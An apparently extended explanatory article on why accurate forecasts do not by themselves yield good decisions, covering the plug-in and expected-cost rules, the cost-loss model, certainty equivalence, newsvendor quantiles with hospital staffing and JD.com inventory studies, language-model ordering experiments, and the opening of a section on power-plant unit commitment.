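# From predictions to decisions: why a good forecast is not yet a good decision

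## What a forecast gives and what a decision needs

A forecast is a statement about something nobody can observe yet, such as tomorrow's rainfall or next month's sales. A decision is a choice among actions whose results depend on that unknown. Most forecasting methods come from statistics and machine learning, while the methods for choosing come mainly from operations research (OR), which models decisions mathematically and searches for the best action. Business schools often use the near-synonym management science. Many organisations now base decisions on statistical forecasts, and a more accurate forecast often leads to a better decision. But some users would do better to ignore even an accurate forecast, because it leaves out much of what a decision requires.

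### The parts of a decision problem

Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, set out the parts of a decision problem in a notation that is now common. The decision-maker must choose an action *z* from the set *Z* of feasible actions, those the constraints allow. The unknown outcome is *Y*, and a cost function *c*(*z*, *y*) gives the cost of action *z* if the outcome is *y*. Before choosing, the decision-maker sees features *X*, which contain information about *Y*.

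Their example is a company with five warehouses and twelve sales locations. The company must decide how much to produce and store at each warehouse before it knows the demand at each location. The features might include past sales, weather forecasts or the volume of web searches for the product. The cost function adds up the costs of advance production, shipping and, where stock falls short, last-minute production at a higher price per unit.

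The forecast gives only what *Y* is likely to be given *X*. The decision also needs costs and constraints, which have to come from accounts, engineers, contracts and the people who will bear the consequences. The notation also assumes that the action does not affect *Y*, but when a shop sets a price, the price changes demand. The shop then needs the treatment effect, which is the difference between the outcome with the action and the outcome without it, but its records show demand only at the prices it charged.

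Forecasts come in two forms. A point forecast is a single number for the unknown quantity, often its average and sometimes its most likely value. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for each possible value. Weather centres produce probabilistic forecasts by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. They then calculate the share of these runs, called an ensemble, in which an event such as rain occurs. A probabilistic forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, rain should fall on about 30% of the days for which the forecast probability of rain is 0.3.

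### Two rules for choosing

The simplest way to use a point forecast ŷ(*x*) is to treat it as true and pick the cheapest action. This is the plug-in rule:

z = argmin over z in Z of c(z, ŷ(x))

where "argmin" means the action that makes the expression smallest. Training a forecast for accuracy and then applying this rule is known as predict-then-optimize. The alternative is the expected-cost rule:

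z = argmin over z in Z of E[c(z, Y) | X = x]

Here E[… | X = x] is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the features. The plug-in rule evaluates the cost at one outcome, while the expected-cost rule averages it over all outcomes and therefore requires a probabilistic forecast or a substitute for one.

Bertsimas and Kallus compared the rules on simulated data for the warehouse problem. They forecast demand with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, and plugged the result in. As they added data, the cost of the plug-in decisions quickly settled above the best achievable level. More data improves the estimate of average demand, but the plug-in rule ignores how demand varies around that average. A method that ignored the features and minimized average cost over all past demands also levelled off too high, although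 it beat the plug-in rule with fewer than about 64 observations. Methods that both used the features and minimized average cost did approach the optimum. One version finds the past occasions whose features most resemble today's and picks the action with the lowest average cost over the demands on those occasions. The size of the gap depends on the costs and distributions chosen for the simulation, so it doesn't show how much a real company would lose.

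### The umbrella and the cost-loss rule

Suppose a commuter is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.3, and on the commuter's own scale of badness, carrying the umbrella rates 1 and getting wet rates 10.

| Action | Cost if it rains (0.3) | Cost if dry (0.7) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave at home | 10 | 0 | 3 |

With a 30% chance of rain, the most likely outcome is a dry day. A commuter who assumes it will be dry compares a loss of 1 for carrying an umbrella with a loss of 0 for leaving it at home, and leaves it. But if getting caught in the rain without it is a loss of 10, the expected loss from leaving it is 0.3 × 10 = 3. That exceeds 1, so carrying the umbrella is the right choice, even though it won't be needed on seven such days out of ten.

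The general rule takes two lines. Let *C* be the cost of protection, *L* the larger loss that it prevents, and *p* the probability of the bad event. Protecting costs *C* whatever happens. Not protecting costs *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so *pL* on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when *pL* > *C*, that is, when

p > C / L

The commuter's threshold is 1/10. It comes from what meteorologists call the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to work by Ångström in 1922.

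The threshold depends on the user's costs, not the weather. The studies that Richardson collects put *C*/*L* at 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. All of these users should act even when the event is unlikely, as long as its probability exceeds their threshold. A yes/no forecast that warns only when the event is more likely than not is of little help to them.

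The rule uses the stated probability as given, so calibration matters. If rain followed only 5% of the forecasts of 0.3, the average loss from leaving the umbrella at home would be 0.5, and carrying it would be a mistake. Forecasters can generally correct such biases by replacing each stated probability with how often the event followed past forecasts of that value.

### When plugging in is good enough

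The commuter went wrong by plugging in the most likely outcome, when the average outcome would have given the right answer. If *y* is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, its average is 0.3. The loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 10*y*, so plugging in 0.3 gives 3, which is exactly the expected loss.

This works because the cost is linear in the unknown. If *c*(*z*, *y*) = *a*(*z*) + *b*(*z*)*y*, then its expected value is *a*(*z*) + *b*(*z*)E[*Y* | *X* = *x*], which is the same formula with the conditional average in place of *y*. The two rules therefore choose the same action if the point forecast is the conditional average and the set of feasible actions is fixed. If the unknown enters a constraint, such as a requirement to ship at least as much as customers demand, a plan that is feasible for average demand may be infeasible for actual demand.

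The rules also agree when the cost is quadratic. Let the cost be the squared miss (*z* − *y*)², and write *m* for the average of *Y* given the features. Expanding the square gives

E[(z − Y)²] = (z − m)² + Var(Y)

The variance of *Y* adds to the expected loss but does not depend on *z*, so the best action is the one that would be best if *Y* were certain to equal *m*. Economists call this certainty equivalence and credit it to Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957), Theil showed that it can also hold for a policy maker who acts in several periods and learns something in between. Under certain conditions, the best first-period action is the one that would be best if every uncertain element were equal to its mean.

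Certainty equivalence is useful in practice because it lets forecasters and planners work separately. QuantEcon's lecture *Certainty Equivalence* explains that the planner solves the problem as if the future were known and then inserts the best forecasts. In its numerical example, raising the standard deviation of the noise from zero to 3 increases the cost but leaves the decision rule unchanged. Some of this convenience remains even when the forecasting model is in doubt. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, found that a planner who wants a rule robust to a wrong model can keep the same optimization step and change only the forecasting step.

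The result fails under small changes to the problem. Suppose the unknown *Y* is the strength of the action's effect, so the planner wants *zY* to hit a target *t* and the loss is (*zY* − *t*)². Plugging in the average *m* for *Y* gives *z* = *t*/*m*. Minimizing the expected loss gives *z* = *tm*/(*m*² + Var(*Y*)), which is smaller in size. A planner who is unsure how strongly an action works should therefore use less of it.

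When costs have a kink, even an exactly right forecast of the average can lead to the wrong decision. In an invented example, either 50 or 150 people want to fly a route, with equal probability, and each pays 1. A 50-seat aircraft costs 30 to operate and a 100-seat aircraft costs 60. Average demand is 100, so the plug-in rule selects the large aircraft, which would earn 40 if full, against 20 for the small one. But the large aircraft carries 50 people half the time and 100 the other half, or 75 on average, so its average profit is only 15. The small aircraft is always full and earns 20, which makes it the better choice.

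The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) prove that when the cost is the distance between action and outcome, planning on the mean costs at most three times the optimum. They also construct cases that come arbitrarily close to that limit. In one, the outcome is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01, and the only possible actions are −1 and +1. The mean is 0, so planning on the mean rates the two actions as equal, although choosing −1 costs 1 on average and choosing +1 costs 2.96. The bound does not apply to other cost functions.

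### Forecast quality and forecast value

The meteorologist Allan Murphy gave this distinction its standard form in a 1993 essay, *What Is a Good Forecast?*. As Brooks and Doswell (1996) summarize it, he separated consistency (whether the forecast matches the forecaster's best judgment), quality (how well forecasts match observations) and value (the benefit or loss to users). Value depends on what users do. If a better model raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.6 on days when it rains, the forecast's quality improves, but a commuter who takes an umbrella whenever the probability is above 0.1 carries it either way and gains nothing.

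Richardson starts with a user who knows only how often the event occurs in the long run, and who therefore either always protects or never does. Perfect forecasts would save this user some amount, and the value of a real forecast is the fraction of that saving it delivers. He applied this measure to forecasts of rain five days ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes/no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 about 40% of the possible saving. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit, and the ratios he lists for real users are all below 0.2. Probabilities from the ensemble were worth more to every user, provided each applied their own threshold.

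Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, found the same pattern in forecasts for the European summer of 2014. The centre's single high-resolution forecast had no value for users with high or low ratios, while the ensemble was useful across a much wider range of ratios.

No single score can therefore rank forecasts for all users. For heavy rain, which occurred on 2% of occasions, Richardson reports that the same ensemble forecasts scored 0.06 on one standard measure of skill and 0.65 on another. The low score equals the forecasts' average value to users spread evenly across all cost-loss ratios, while the high score is close to their value to the user who benefits most. Murphy warned that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear and may not be monotonic, so a forecast can improve on one measure of quality and become less useful to some users.

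Expected cost also has limits as a measure of what users want, because it requires losses to be expressed as numbers and assumes that users care only about the long-run average. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considered a month of daily warnings for a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The system with the lowest expected loss gave false alarms on 8% of the harmless days. Minimizing the risk of a very costly month raised that figure to 23%. A user who could not survive such a month has good reason to accept the extra false alarms. One remedy is to keep minimizing expected cost, but with a cost function that rises more than proportionally with the size of the loss.

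### From wartime research to "prescriptive analytics"

Operations research developed from the study of a forecasting device, Britain's new early-warning radar. In 1937 scientists at the Bawdsey Research Station began to study how the radar worked in use, including the people who operated it. During the war, similar groups advised all the services. One of them, at the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command, studied the depth charges that aircraft dropped on submarines. The charges exploded at 100 feet, but a submarine that had had time to dive that deep had also had time to turn away, so the aircraft's crew no longer knew where it was. The analysts proposed a setting of 25 feet, to hit submarines still near the surface. The share of submerged submarines sunk in attacks rose from 1% to 7%. The new setting made better use of what the crews knew, without improving their predictions of a submarine's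 course.

After the war, the field gained linear programming, a method for choosing quantities that minimize a linear cost under linear constraints. Its early users mostly treated demand as known. In *Recent Advances in Linear Programming*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Dantzig (1955), who had developed the method's main algorithm, described how planners coped with surprises. They put "plenty of fat" in the system by setting consumption rates and travel times well above actual needs. He thought this was harmless when capacity was ample but likely to produce plans far from the best when capacity was short.

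His alternative, in *Linear Programming under Uncertainty* (1955), was to divide activities into stages. The planner fixes only the first stage at the outset and chooses the later ones after seeing the demand, an idea now called recourse. Allen Ferguson and Dantzig's *The Allocation of Aircraft to Routes* (1956) compared an allocation for uncertain demand with "the usual procedure" of fixing demand at its expected value, using an example with four types of aircraft and five routes. When Paul Jensen reworked the example in *Aircraft Allocation to Routes*, for Operations Research Models and Methods, the plan for average demand showed the better profit on paper because the calculation counted every allocated seat as sold. The plug-in rule had a name by 1960, when Madansky's *Use of the "expected value solution" in linear programming under uncertainty* examined it alongside the "fat" technique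 of planning on pessimistic values.

The vocabulary of business analytics came half a century later. Moesmann and Pedersen (2024), in *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications*, trace the term "prescriptive analytics" to a 2010 IBM paper, which divided the subject into descriptive analytics (what happened), predictive analytics (what will happen) and prescriptive analytics (how to make it happen). A 2013 diagram that researchers commonly attribute to the consultancy Gartner arranged such labels as a ladder of rising difficulty and value. The ladder is a fair picture of how companies buy software but a misleading guide to method, because it suggests that an analyst can finish the forecast first and then add the decision, which is the plug-in rule again. *Bridging the gap between predictive and prescriptive analytics* notes that firms apply prediction far more than prescription.

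At the end of a graduate seminar on forecasting, the computer scientist Ben Recht asked, "just because you can forecast, then what?" In *Beyond the Forecast*, Recht (2026) answers that success comes from imagining what might happen and planning the response, and he doubts that numerical forecasts deserve the central place they usually get. The nine cases that follow, from hospital rosters to the Colorado River, test when plugging a forecast directly into a decision is good enough and what a decision-maker needs when it is not.

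## How many nurses to roster and how much stock to order

A hospital emergency department must decide how many nurses to put on a shift before it knows how many patients will come. If it rosters too few, it has to call in agency nurses at a higher wage. If it rosters too many, it pays regular nurses it did not need. *The Big Data Newsvendor* (Ban and Rudin, 2019) studies this choice using a year of records from a large teaching hospital in the United Kingdom.

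Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must buy papers in the morning, loses a sale for each paper they are short and cannot return those left over. The cost has a kink where supply equals demand, so average demand is generally the wrong number to plan on.

### The newsvendor rule

Let *D* be the unknown demand and *q* the quantity ordered. Each unit short costs *cu* and each surplus unit costs *co*, so the cost is

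c(q, D) = cu · max(D − q, 0) + co · max(q − D, 0)

Suppose the planner has settled on *q* units and considers adding one more. If demand exceeds *q*, the extra unit prevents a shortage and saves *cu*. Otherwise it adds to the surplus and costs *co*. It is worth adding as long as

cu · P(D > q) > co · P(D ≤ q)

As *q* grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, and the planner should stop where they meet. Writing *F*(*q*) for the probability that demand is at most *q*, this happens when *cu*(1 − *F*(*q*)) = *co* *F*(*q*), which gives

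F(q*) = cu / (cu + co)

The best order is therefore a quantile of demand, the level that demand stays at or below with probability *cu*/(*cu* + *co*). This probability is called the critical ratio. For a seller who buys at cost *c*, sells at price *p* and throws away what is left, a missed sale costs *cu* = *p* − *c* and an unsold unit costs *co* = *c*, so the ratio is (*p* − *c*)/*p*.

Deciding whether to add each unit is like the umbrella problem, and the unit is worth having when the chance of needing it exceeds *co*/(*cu* + *co*). If the two costs are equal, this ratio is 0.5 and the best order is the median, which is also the mean if the distribution is symmetric. If the costs differ, the mean is the best order only by coincidence. The planner then still needs only one number from the forecast, a quantile other than the median, but problems such as scheduling power plants require more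 than one.

### What the right quantile is worth

Suppose demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and each unit short costs three times as much as each unit left over, so *cu* = 3 and *co* = 1. If a planner orders the mean, the shortage and the surplus each average 7.98 units over all days. The expected cost is 3 × 7.98 + 1 × 7.98 = 31.9.

The critical ratio is 3/4, and the 0.75 quantile of a normal distribution lies 0.674 standard deviations above its mean, at about 113.5. Ordering that amount cuts the average shortage to 3.0 and raises the average surplus to 16.5. The expected cost falls by 20%, to 25.4, with no change in the forecast.

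Now suppose a better forecaster cuts the standard deviation by a fifth, to 16, but still orders the mean. The expected cost is 25.5. The improvement in the forecast might take years of work, yet it lowers the cost only as much as using the worse forecast correctly would have. Using the better forecast correctly would bring the cost down to 20.3.

The gain grows quickly as the costs become more unequal. The figures below again assume a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

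| Shortage cost ÷ surplus cost | Critical ratio | Best order | Expected cost at the mean | Expected cost at the best order | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 113.5 | 31.9 | 25.4 | 20% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 125.6 | 79.8 | 35.1 | 56% |
| 19 | 0.95 | 132.9 | 159.6 | 41.3 | 74% |

With normal demand, the expected cost is proportional to the standard deviation under either rule. The last column therefore also shows how much a planner who keeps ordering the mean would have to cut the forecast error to match the other rule's expected cost.

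A rough idea of the spread is enough to get most of the possible saving. A planner who believes the standard deviation is 10 when it is really 20 orders 106.7 and pays 27.0, and so still gets about three quarters of that saving.

### The emergency-room records

The hospital's records give the number of patients in the emergency room every two hours from July 2008 to June 2009. Ban and Rudin assumed that five patients need one nurse and that an agency nurse costs 2.5 times as much per hour as a regular one. They set the cost of a shortage at 2.5 and the cost of a surplus at 1, which makes the critical ratio 2.5/3.5, or 0.71.

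A ratio of 0.71 is high if wages are the only cost. The hospital would have had to pay a regular nurse for the same hours, so an agency nurse costs it only 1.5 extra, and the ratio should be 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A ratio of 0.71 is reasonable if a shortage also does harm that the wage bill leaves out, such as longer waits. The number of nurses to roster depends directly on which costs the hospital counts, and a better forecast cannot settle which ones it should count.

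The benchmark is the 0.71 quantile of past demand for the same day of the week, which Ban and Rudin say reflects how hospitals staff in practice. They compared it with several methods that use the day of the week, the time of day and up to two weeks of past demand as features. Some versions added summary statistics of past demand, such as its average.

One of these methods keeps the forecast as a separate step. A regression predicts demand from the features, then the planner assumes the errors are normally distributed and takes the 0.71 quantile.

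Another method fits a formula for the staffing level directly, without a forecast: *q*(*x*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ. The computer picks the coefficients that would have given the lowest average staffing cost over the past shifts. Statisticians call this quantile regression. Because it weights each nurse short by 2.5 and each nurse too many by 1, it estimates the 0.71 quantile, whereas ordinary regression penalizes squared errors and estimates an average. With many features, the formula can fit the noise in past data, so Ban and Rudin also tried versions that penalize large coefficients, a technique called regularization.

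A third approach weights each past shift by how closely its features resemble those of the coming shift. It then sorts the past shifts from lowest to highest demand, adds up their weights, and uses the demand at which the total first reaches the critical ratio. In an invented example, five past shifts needed 8, 10, 11, 14 and 16 nurses and have weights of 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15. The running totals are 0.10, 0.40, 0.60, 0.85 and 1, so a critical ratio of 0.71 gives 14 nurses, although the weighted average is 11.9.

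Ban and Rudin fitted the methods on 16 weeks of data, tuned them on the next 8 and tested them on 8 more.

| Method | Average cost (normalized) | Saving against the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile for the day of the week (benchmark) | 1.52 | – |
| Regression forecast, then quantile | 1.28 | 16% |
| Formula trained on cost | 1.33 | 13% |
| Formula trained on cost, with penalty and summary statistics | 1.17 | 23% |
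| Weighted past shifts, with summary statistics | 1.16 | 24% |

At a nurse's salary of £25,000, the best method would have saved £46,555 a year and the plain regression £30,952. A hospital could have made two thirds of the largest saving by producing an ordinary forecast and then taking the right quantile of it. The case for skipping the forecast rests on the remaining third, which is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals for the regression and the best method overlap, and the paper reports significance tests only against the benchmark.

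The benchmark was also easy to beat. It ignores the time of day, so it gives the same staffing level at four in the morning as at four in the afternoon. Some of the saving must come just from adjusting for the hour. And the methods set staffing only six hours ahead, using recent patient numbers that a hospital would not have if it fixed its roster weeks in advance.

The separate forecast did fail badly when Ban and Rudin added the summary statistics to the plain regression. Its average cost rose to 12.57, about eight times the benchmark. With the same inputs, the formula trained on cost produced a statistically significant saving only when they penalized its coefficients.

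Leaving out features causes errors that more data cannot remove. Ban and Rudin prove this for a simple case in which demand follows one distribution on some days and a higher one on others. A planner who pools all the days converges on the quantile of the mixture, which is too high for the quiet days and too low for the busy ones. But each added feature makes it easier to fit noise. Their bound on the gap between a formula's cost on past data and its cost on new data grows with the number of features and shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations.

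They also warn that the method that worked best in their study may not work best elsewhere. *Collective Wisdom* (2025) supports this with nurse-staffing data from another hospital, where weighting past shifts did poorly. Demand there had clear linear trends, which an average over similar past cases struggles to follow.

A hospital can also make this decision in two stages. Researchers at Columbia Business School divided emergency-department staffing into a base roster for the expected number of patients and a later "surge" stage, when better predictions are available. The surge stage, a form of recourse, includes a safety margin that grows with the square root of the workload, as random fluctuations typically do, and a further adjustment for prediction errors. *AI-Driven Nurse Staffing Can Cut Costs and Maintain Patient Access* puts the estimated saving at 10 to 15% of staffing costs, or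 about $1.4 million a year for one department.

### Weighting past cases by similarity

The weighting method works for other costs too. Bertsimas and Kallus propose it for any problem in which the decision-maker has past features *x*ᵢ, past outcomes *y*ᵢ and a cost function:

z(x) = argmin over z in Z of Σ wᵢ(x) c(z, yᵢ)

The weight *w*ᵢ(*x*) measures how relevant past case *i* is to today's features *x*, and the weights add up to 1. The version from the warehouse simulation gives equal weight to the *k* most similar cases and none to the rest. A random forest can also supply the weights, based on how often its trees put a past case in the same group as today's case.

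The weighted cases serve as a probabilistic forecast. The forecaster does not need to assume a normal distribution or any other shape, or to know the cost function in advance. If the agency wage rises, the hospital can keep the same weights and use a higher quantile.

Bertsimas and Kallus applied their approach to an inventory problem at the distribution arm of an international media company, which shipped about a billion units a year. They combined the company's own records with public data from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Google, which reveal how much interest a title attracts. To measure the result they defined a coefficient of prescriptiveness:

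P = 1 − (cost of the method − cost with perfect foresight) / (cost without features − cost with perfect foresight)

It equals 1 for decisions as good as those made with perfect foresight, 0 for decisions no better than those made without the features, and is negative for decisions that are worse. Decisions based on the media company's data scored 0.88, which means they closed 88% of the gap between ignoring the features and knowing demand in advance.

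The coefficient, *P*, is modelled on *R*², the usual measure of how much of the variation a forecast explains, but the two can differ widely. Suppose that, in the earlier example, demand has a standard deviation of 20 for a planner without features and 16 for one with them. *R*² is 1 − 16²/20² = 0.36. If both planners order the right quantile, their costs are 25.4 and 20.3. The cost with perfect foresight would be zero, so *P* = 1 − 20.3/25.4 = 0.20. If the planner with features orders the mean instead, the cost rises to 25.5 and *P* falls just below zero, while *R*² remains 0.36.

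A low coefficient can result from uninformative features or from a method that uses them badly, and the coefficient does not show which. It is still convenient for comparing methods. *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization* (2023) lists later uses in energy trading, capacity planning and portfolio choice, and proposes choosing decisions to maximize the coefficient directly.

### Forecast accuracy and the cost of stock

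Retailers with thousands of products often choose a forecasting method by its accuracy. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, tested how well this works. They used data from the M5 forecasting competition, in which entrants forecast 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart, 30,490 of them at the most detailed level (*M5 accuracy competition*).

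The researchers used several popular methods to produce quantile forecasts, then simulated a common stock policy in which the shop orders enough at each review to bring its stock up to a target level. They added up the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales.

Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost about as much as losing sales, or more. When losing sales cost more than holding stock, the most accurate method was not always the best choice, especially when the shop reviewed its stock often, when deliveries came quickly and when products sold only occasionally.

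The newsvendor rule suggests a reason. If lost sales are expensive, the shop needs to stock to a high quantile of demand, and a method can be accurate over most of the distribution but misjudge the rare days of high demand. For a product that sells nothing on most days, a forecast close to zero can score well but is useless for deciding how many to keep on the shelf. Shops usually want to avoid lost sales, so accuracy is often a poor guide. A retailer can instead compare forecasting methods by running past data through its own stock policy and calculating the costs under each.

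### A network that outputs orders

The newsvendor rule covers one period. An online retailer can sell today's leftover stock tomorrow, each order affects later ones, and delivery times are uncertain. No simple formula gives the best order under these conditions. In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues trained a neural network to produce orders for the Chinese retailer JD.com.

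To train it, they needed examples of good orders, so for each past order date they calculated the best order given the demand and delivery times that followed. They proved that this calculation has a simple solution. If storing a unit costs 1 a day, being short of a unit costs 3 a day, and the next delivery arrives ten days after this one, the best order covers demand for the first eight days, less any stock in hand. A unit that a customer wants on the eighth day costs 7 to store until then, but 9 if the customer must wait three days for the next delivery. A unit wanted on the ninth day costs 8 to store but 6 to deliver late, so it is cheaper to let the customer wait.

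The network then learned to approximate these orders using only what the company knew when it placed each one. One part processes past demand, another processes delivery times, and later layers combine the results with the current stock and the time between reviews. The network still forecasts demand and delivery time as well. Training includes a small penalty for errors in these forecasts because this speeds up learning, and staff can inspect the forecasts when an order looks strange.

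The network can learn from good examples and still handle uncertainty badly. In the newsvendor problem, the best order in hindsight equals demand. A network trained to match that order by minimizing squared error would learn to order the mean demand, which is the plug-in mistake again. Training must instead penalize shortages and surpluses according to their costs.

Qi and colleagues first tested the network on past data for 24,333 food products, with shortages costing nine times as much as storage. Its orders cost 23% more than orders made with perfect foresight. Two methods that forecast demand with the same kind of neural network, and then calculated orders from the forecasts, cost 36% and 38% more than perfect foresight, and a textbook formula that assumes normally distributed demand cost 48% more.

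The network's orders were about 10% cheaper than those of the two-step methods. Qi and colleagues suspect that errors in the forecasts of demand and delivery time compound when the second step combines them. But both two-step methods also simplified the problem by using a single number for the delivery time, and one used a single number for demand as well. A fuller treatment would need the joint distribution of demand and delivery times and a calculation that the researchers consider intractable. The test is therefore evidence that the network does better than the forecast-based methods a retailer could realistically use, but it doesn't show how the network compares with the best possible use of a forecast.

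The field experiment ran from March 30 to April 30, 2020. The network placed the orders for 6,097 combinations of product and distribution centre, covering tea sets, baking supplies and seasonings. JD.com's existing system, which forecast first and then calculated orders, handled the rest. Costs in the network's group were 40.4% lower than in a comparison group. Both holding costs and shortage costs were lower, by 26% and 52% respectively.

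The company's marketing and retail staff volunteered products for the network, so the assignment was not random. The researchers picked comparison products with similar demand and delivery times, and also compared each group with its own costs in the month before. Costs fell from 1,569 to 1,095 in the network's group and rose from 1,674 to 1,837 in the comparison group. If costs in the network's group would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the network cut them by about 37%.

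That is strong evidence that the new system did better, but weaker evidence that skipping the forecast caused the improvement, because the gain is far larger than the 10% in the test on past data. In that test, even the textbook formula trailed the network by only 17%. The rest of the gain may come from weaknesses in JD.com's existing system, from differences between the products or from the choice of volunteers. China's economy was also recovering from its first pandemic lockdowns that month, and demand may have changed differently across products.

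### What skipping the forecast gains and loses

Training a forecasting model on the cost of the resulting decisions helps most when the model cannot match the shape of the true relationship. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, explains that if a model cannot fit that relationship everywhere, it is better to make its errors where they do little harm. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship must be wrong somewhere, and we need the decision costs to tell where errors do little harm. Decision-focused learning applies the same idea to models that still produce a forecast, such as predicted travel times.

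If the model can represent the true relationship, the advantage reverses. A decision or its cost contains less information than the demand figure behind it. Two different forecasts may lead to the same order, and a method trained only on the order cannot learn from the difference, so it needs more data to do as well as an ordinary forecast. Neither the hospital nor JD.com could know beforehand which case applied, so the practical course is to test both approaches on data that was not used to train either.

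A forecast is also easier to reuse. The hospital could use one forecast of patient numbers to roster nurses, order supplies and plan beds, with a critical ratio for each decision. A formula trained to roster nurses at a ratio of 0.71 does only that, and the hospital must refit it if agency wages change. If the formula recommends an unusual number of nurses, staff cannot easily tell whether the reason is that many patients are likely or that there is a small chance of many patients. A probabilistic forecast shows both the likely number of patients and the chance of many more.

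### When people place the orders

Many firms leave the final order to a person, and people tend to order too close to mean demand. Schweitzer and Cachon showed this in a 2000 experiment. Participants bought an invented product for several rounds, knowing that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. They sold each unit for 12 francs. In the high-profit version, a unit cost 3 francs, so the critical ratio was 9/12 and the best order was 225. In the low-profit version, it cost 9 francs, so the ratio was 3/12 and the best order was 75.

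*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) reports from the original data that people ordered 177 on average in the high-profit version and 134 in the low-profit one. Fear of losses cannot explain both results, because it would lead people to order too little in each case. A common explanation is that people start from average demand and do not move far enough from it.

The mistake is much more expensive on the low-profit product. A buyer who ordered 177 of the high-profit product every round would give up about 5% of the best expected profit, while ordering 134 of the low-profit one would give up about 60%. So a firm that corrects only its buyers' costliest errors should look first at goods with thin margins.

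### When language models place the orders

Liu and colleagues gave the same task to three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's small LLaMA-8B. Each played 15 rounds of each version and learned the demand and its profit after every round. Without the newsvendor formula, all three ordered too little of the high-profit product and too much of the low-profit one.

| Who ordered | Average order, high-profit (best: 225) | Average order, low-profit (best: 75) |
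|---|---|---|
| People | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

The two GPT models did about as well as people on the high-profit product. On the low-profit one, all three models did worse. For that product, any fixed order above 151 loses money on average, and each model ordered more than that on average.

The models also raised their orders after high demand and lowered them after low demand, although each round's demand was independent of the last. After its largest misses, GPT-4o moved its order towards the latest demand in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on which version came first, while people did so in 17% to 38% of cases.

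With the formula, and with demand now between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4o's average orders were within about 1 unit of the best. GPT-4 missed by 5 to 14 units, far less than before. LLaMA-8B still missed by as much as 123, partly because it calculated the ratio wrongly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the biases persist even when the models have the formula, and they attribute this to the models' architecture. Their results support that only in part, because most of GPT-4o's earlier error, at least, seems to have come from not having the formula.

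*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found the same pull towards the mean in six models. Average orders ranged from 117 to 184 for the high-profit product and from 110 to 171 for the low-profit one. But the researchers had the models stand in for human participants, so a biased order may be a good imitation of people. However, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found that models' orders varied much less from round to round than people's.

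GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, so their orders are weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 would do. A model that can run code can compute a quantile in one line. The experiments are better evidence of what happens when a model reads a description of the problem and picks a number by judgement.

*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) concludes that a formal solver is indispensable when a lot of money depends on the trade-off between holding stock and losing sales. The choice of method mattered less where a tight limit on order size left little room for different decisions.

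*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested two ways of combining a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with a standard inventory rule on 1,320 problems. In the first, the model estimated demand and other unknowns, and the rule calculated the order. In the second, the rule recommended an order, and the model could override it. Both combinations scored higher than the rule alone or the model alone. On a scale where higher is better, the model scored 0.494 alone, 0.501 when it supplied estimates to the rule, and 0.538 when it reviewed the rule's recommendation. The difference between the first two scores is well within the margin of error.

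## Scheduling power plants for an uncertain day

Each day, the operator of an electricity grid decides which power plants will run the next. A large coal plant can take many hours to start, and once running it usually has to stay on for a minimum time. The operator must therefore commit to running such plants before it knows how much power people will use or how strongly the wind will blow. If it commits to too few, it can call on fast plants such as gas turbines, which start within minutes but produce more expensive power.

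Unit commitment is the choice of which plants to switch on, and dispatch is the later choice of how much each one produces. The main unknown is net demand, which is demand minus the output of wind and solar farms. Whether the plants will be available is also uncertain. DiGangi (2026), in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*, reports that the energy lost to unavailable plants in North America rose in 2025 by 39.8 terawatt-hours for coal and 19.1 for gas.

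A hospital choosing one staffing level needed only one quantile of demand. A grid operator usually needs more from the forecast than one number per hour, because it chooses among many plants, in many places and hours, and can correct part of its plan later.

### Committing now and correcting later

The standard way to write this problem is Dantzig's idea of recourse in its simplest form, a two-stage stochastic program:

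min over x in X of f(x) + E[Q(x, ξ)]

Q(x, ξ) = min over y in Y(x, ξ) of g(y)

The first-stage decision *x* is the set of plants to commit, and *f*(*x*) is their cost. The symbol ξ (xi) stands for everything still unknown, such as demand and wind. After seeing ξ, the operator chooses a correction *y* from the set *Y*(*x*, ξ) of corrections that are still possible. *Q* is the cost of the best correction.

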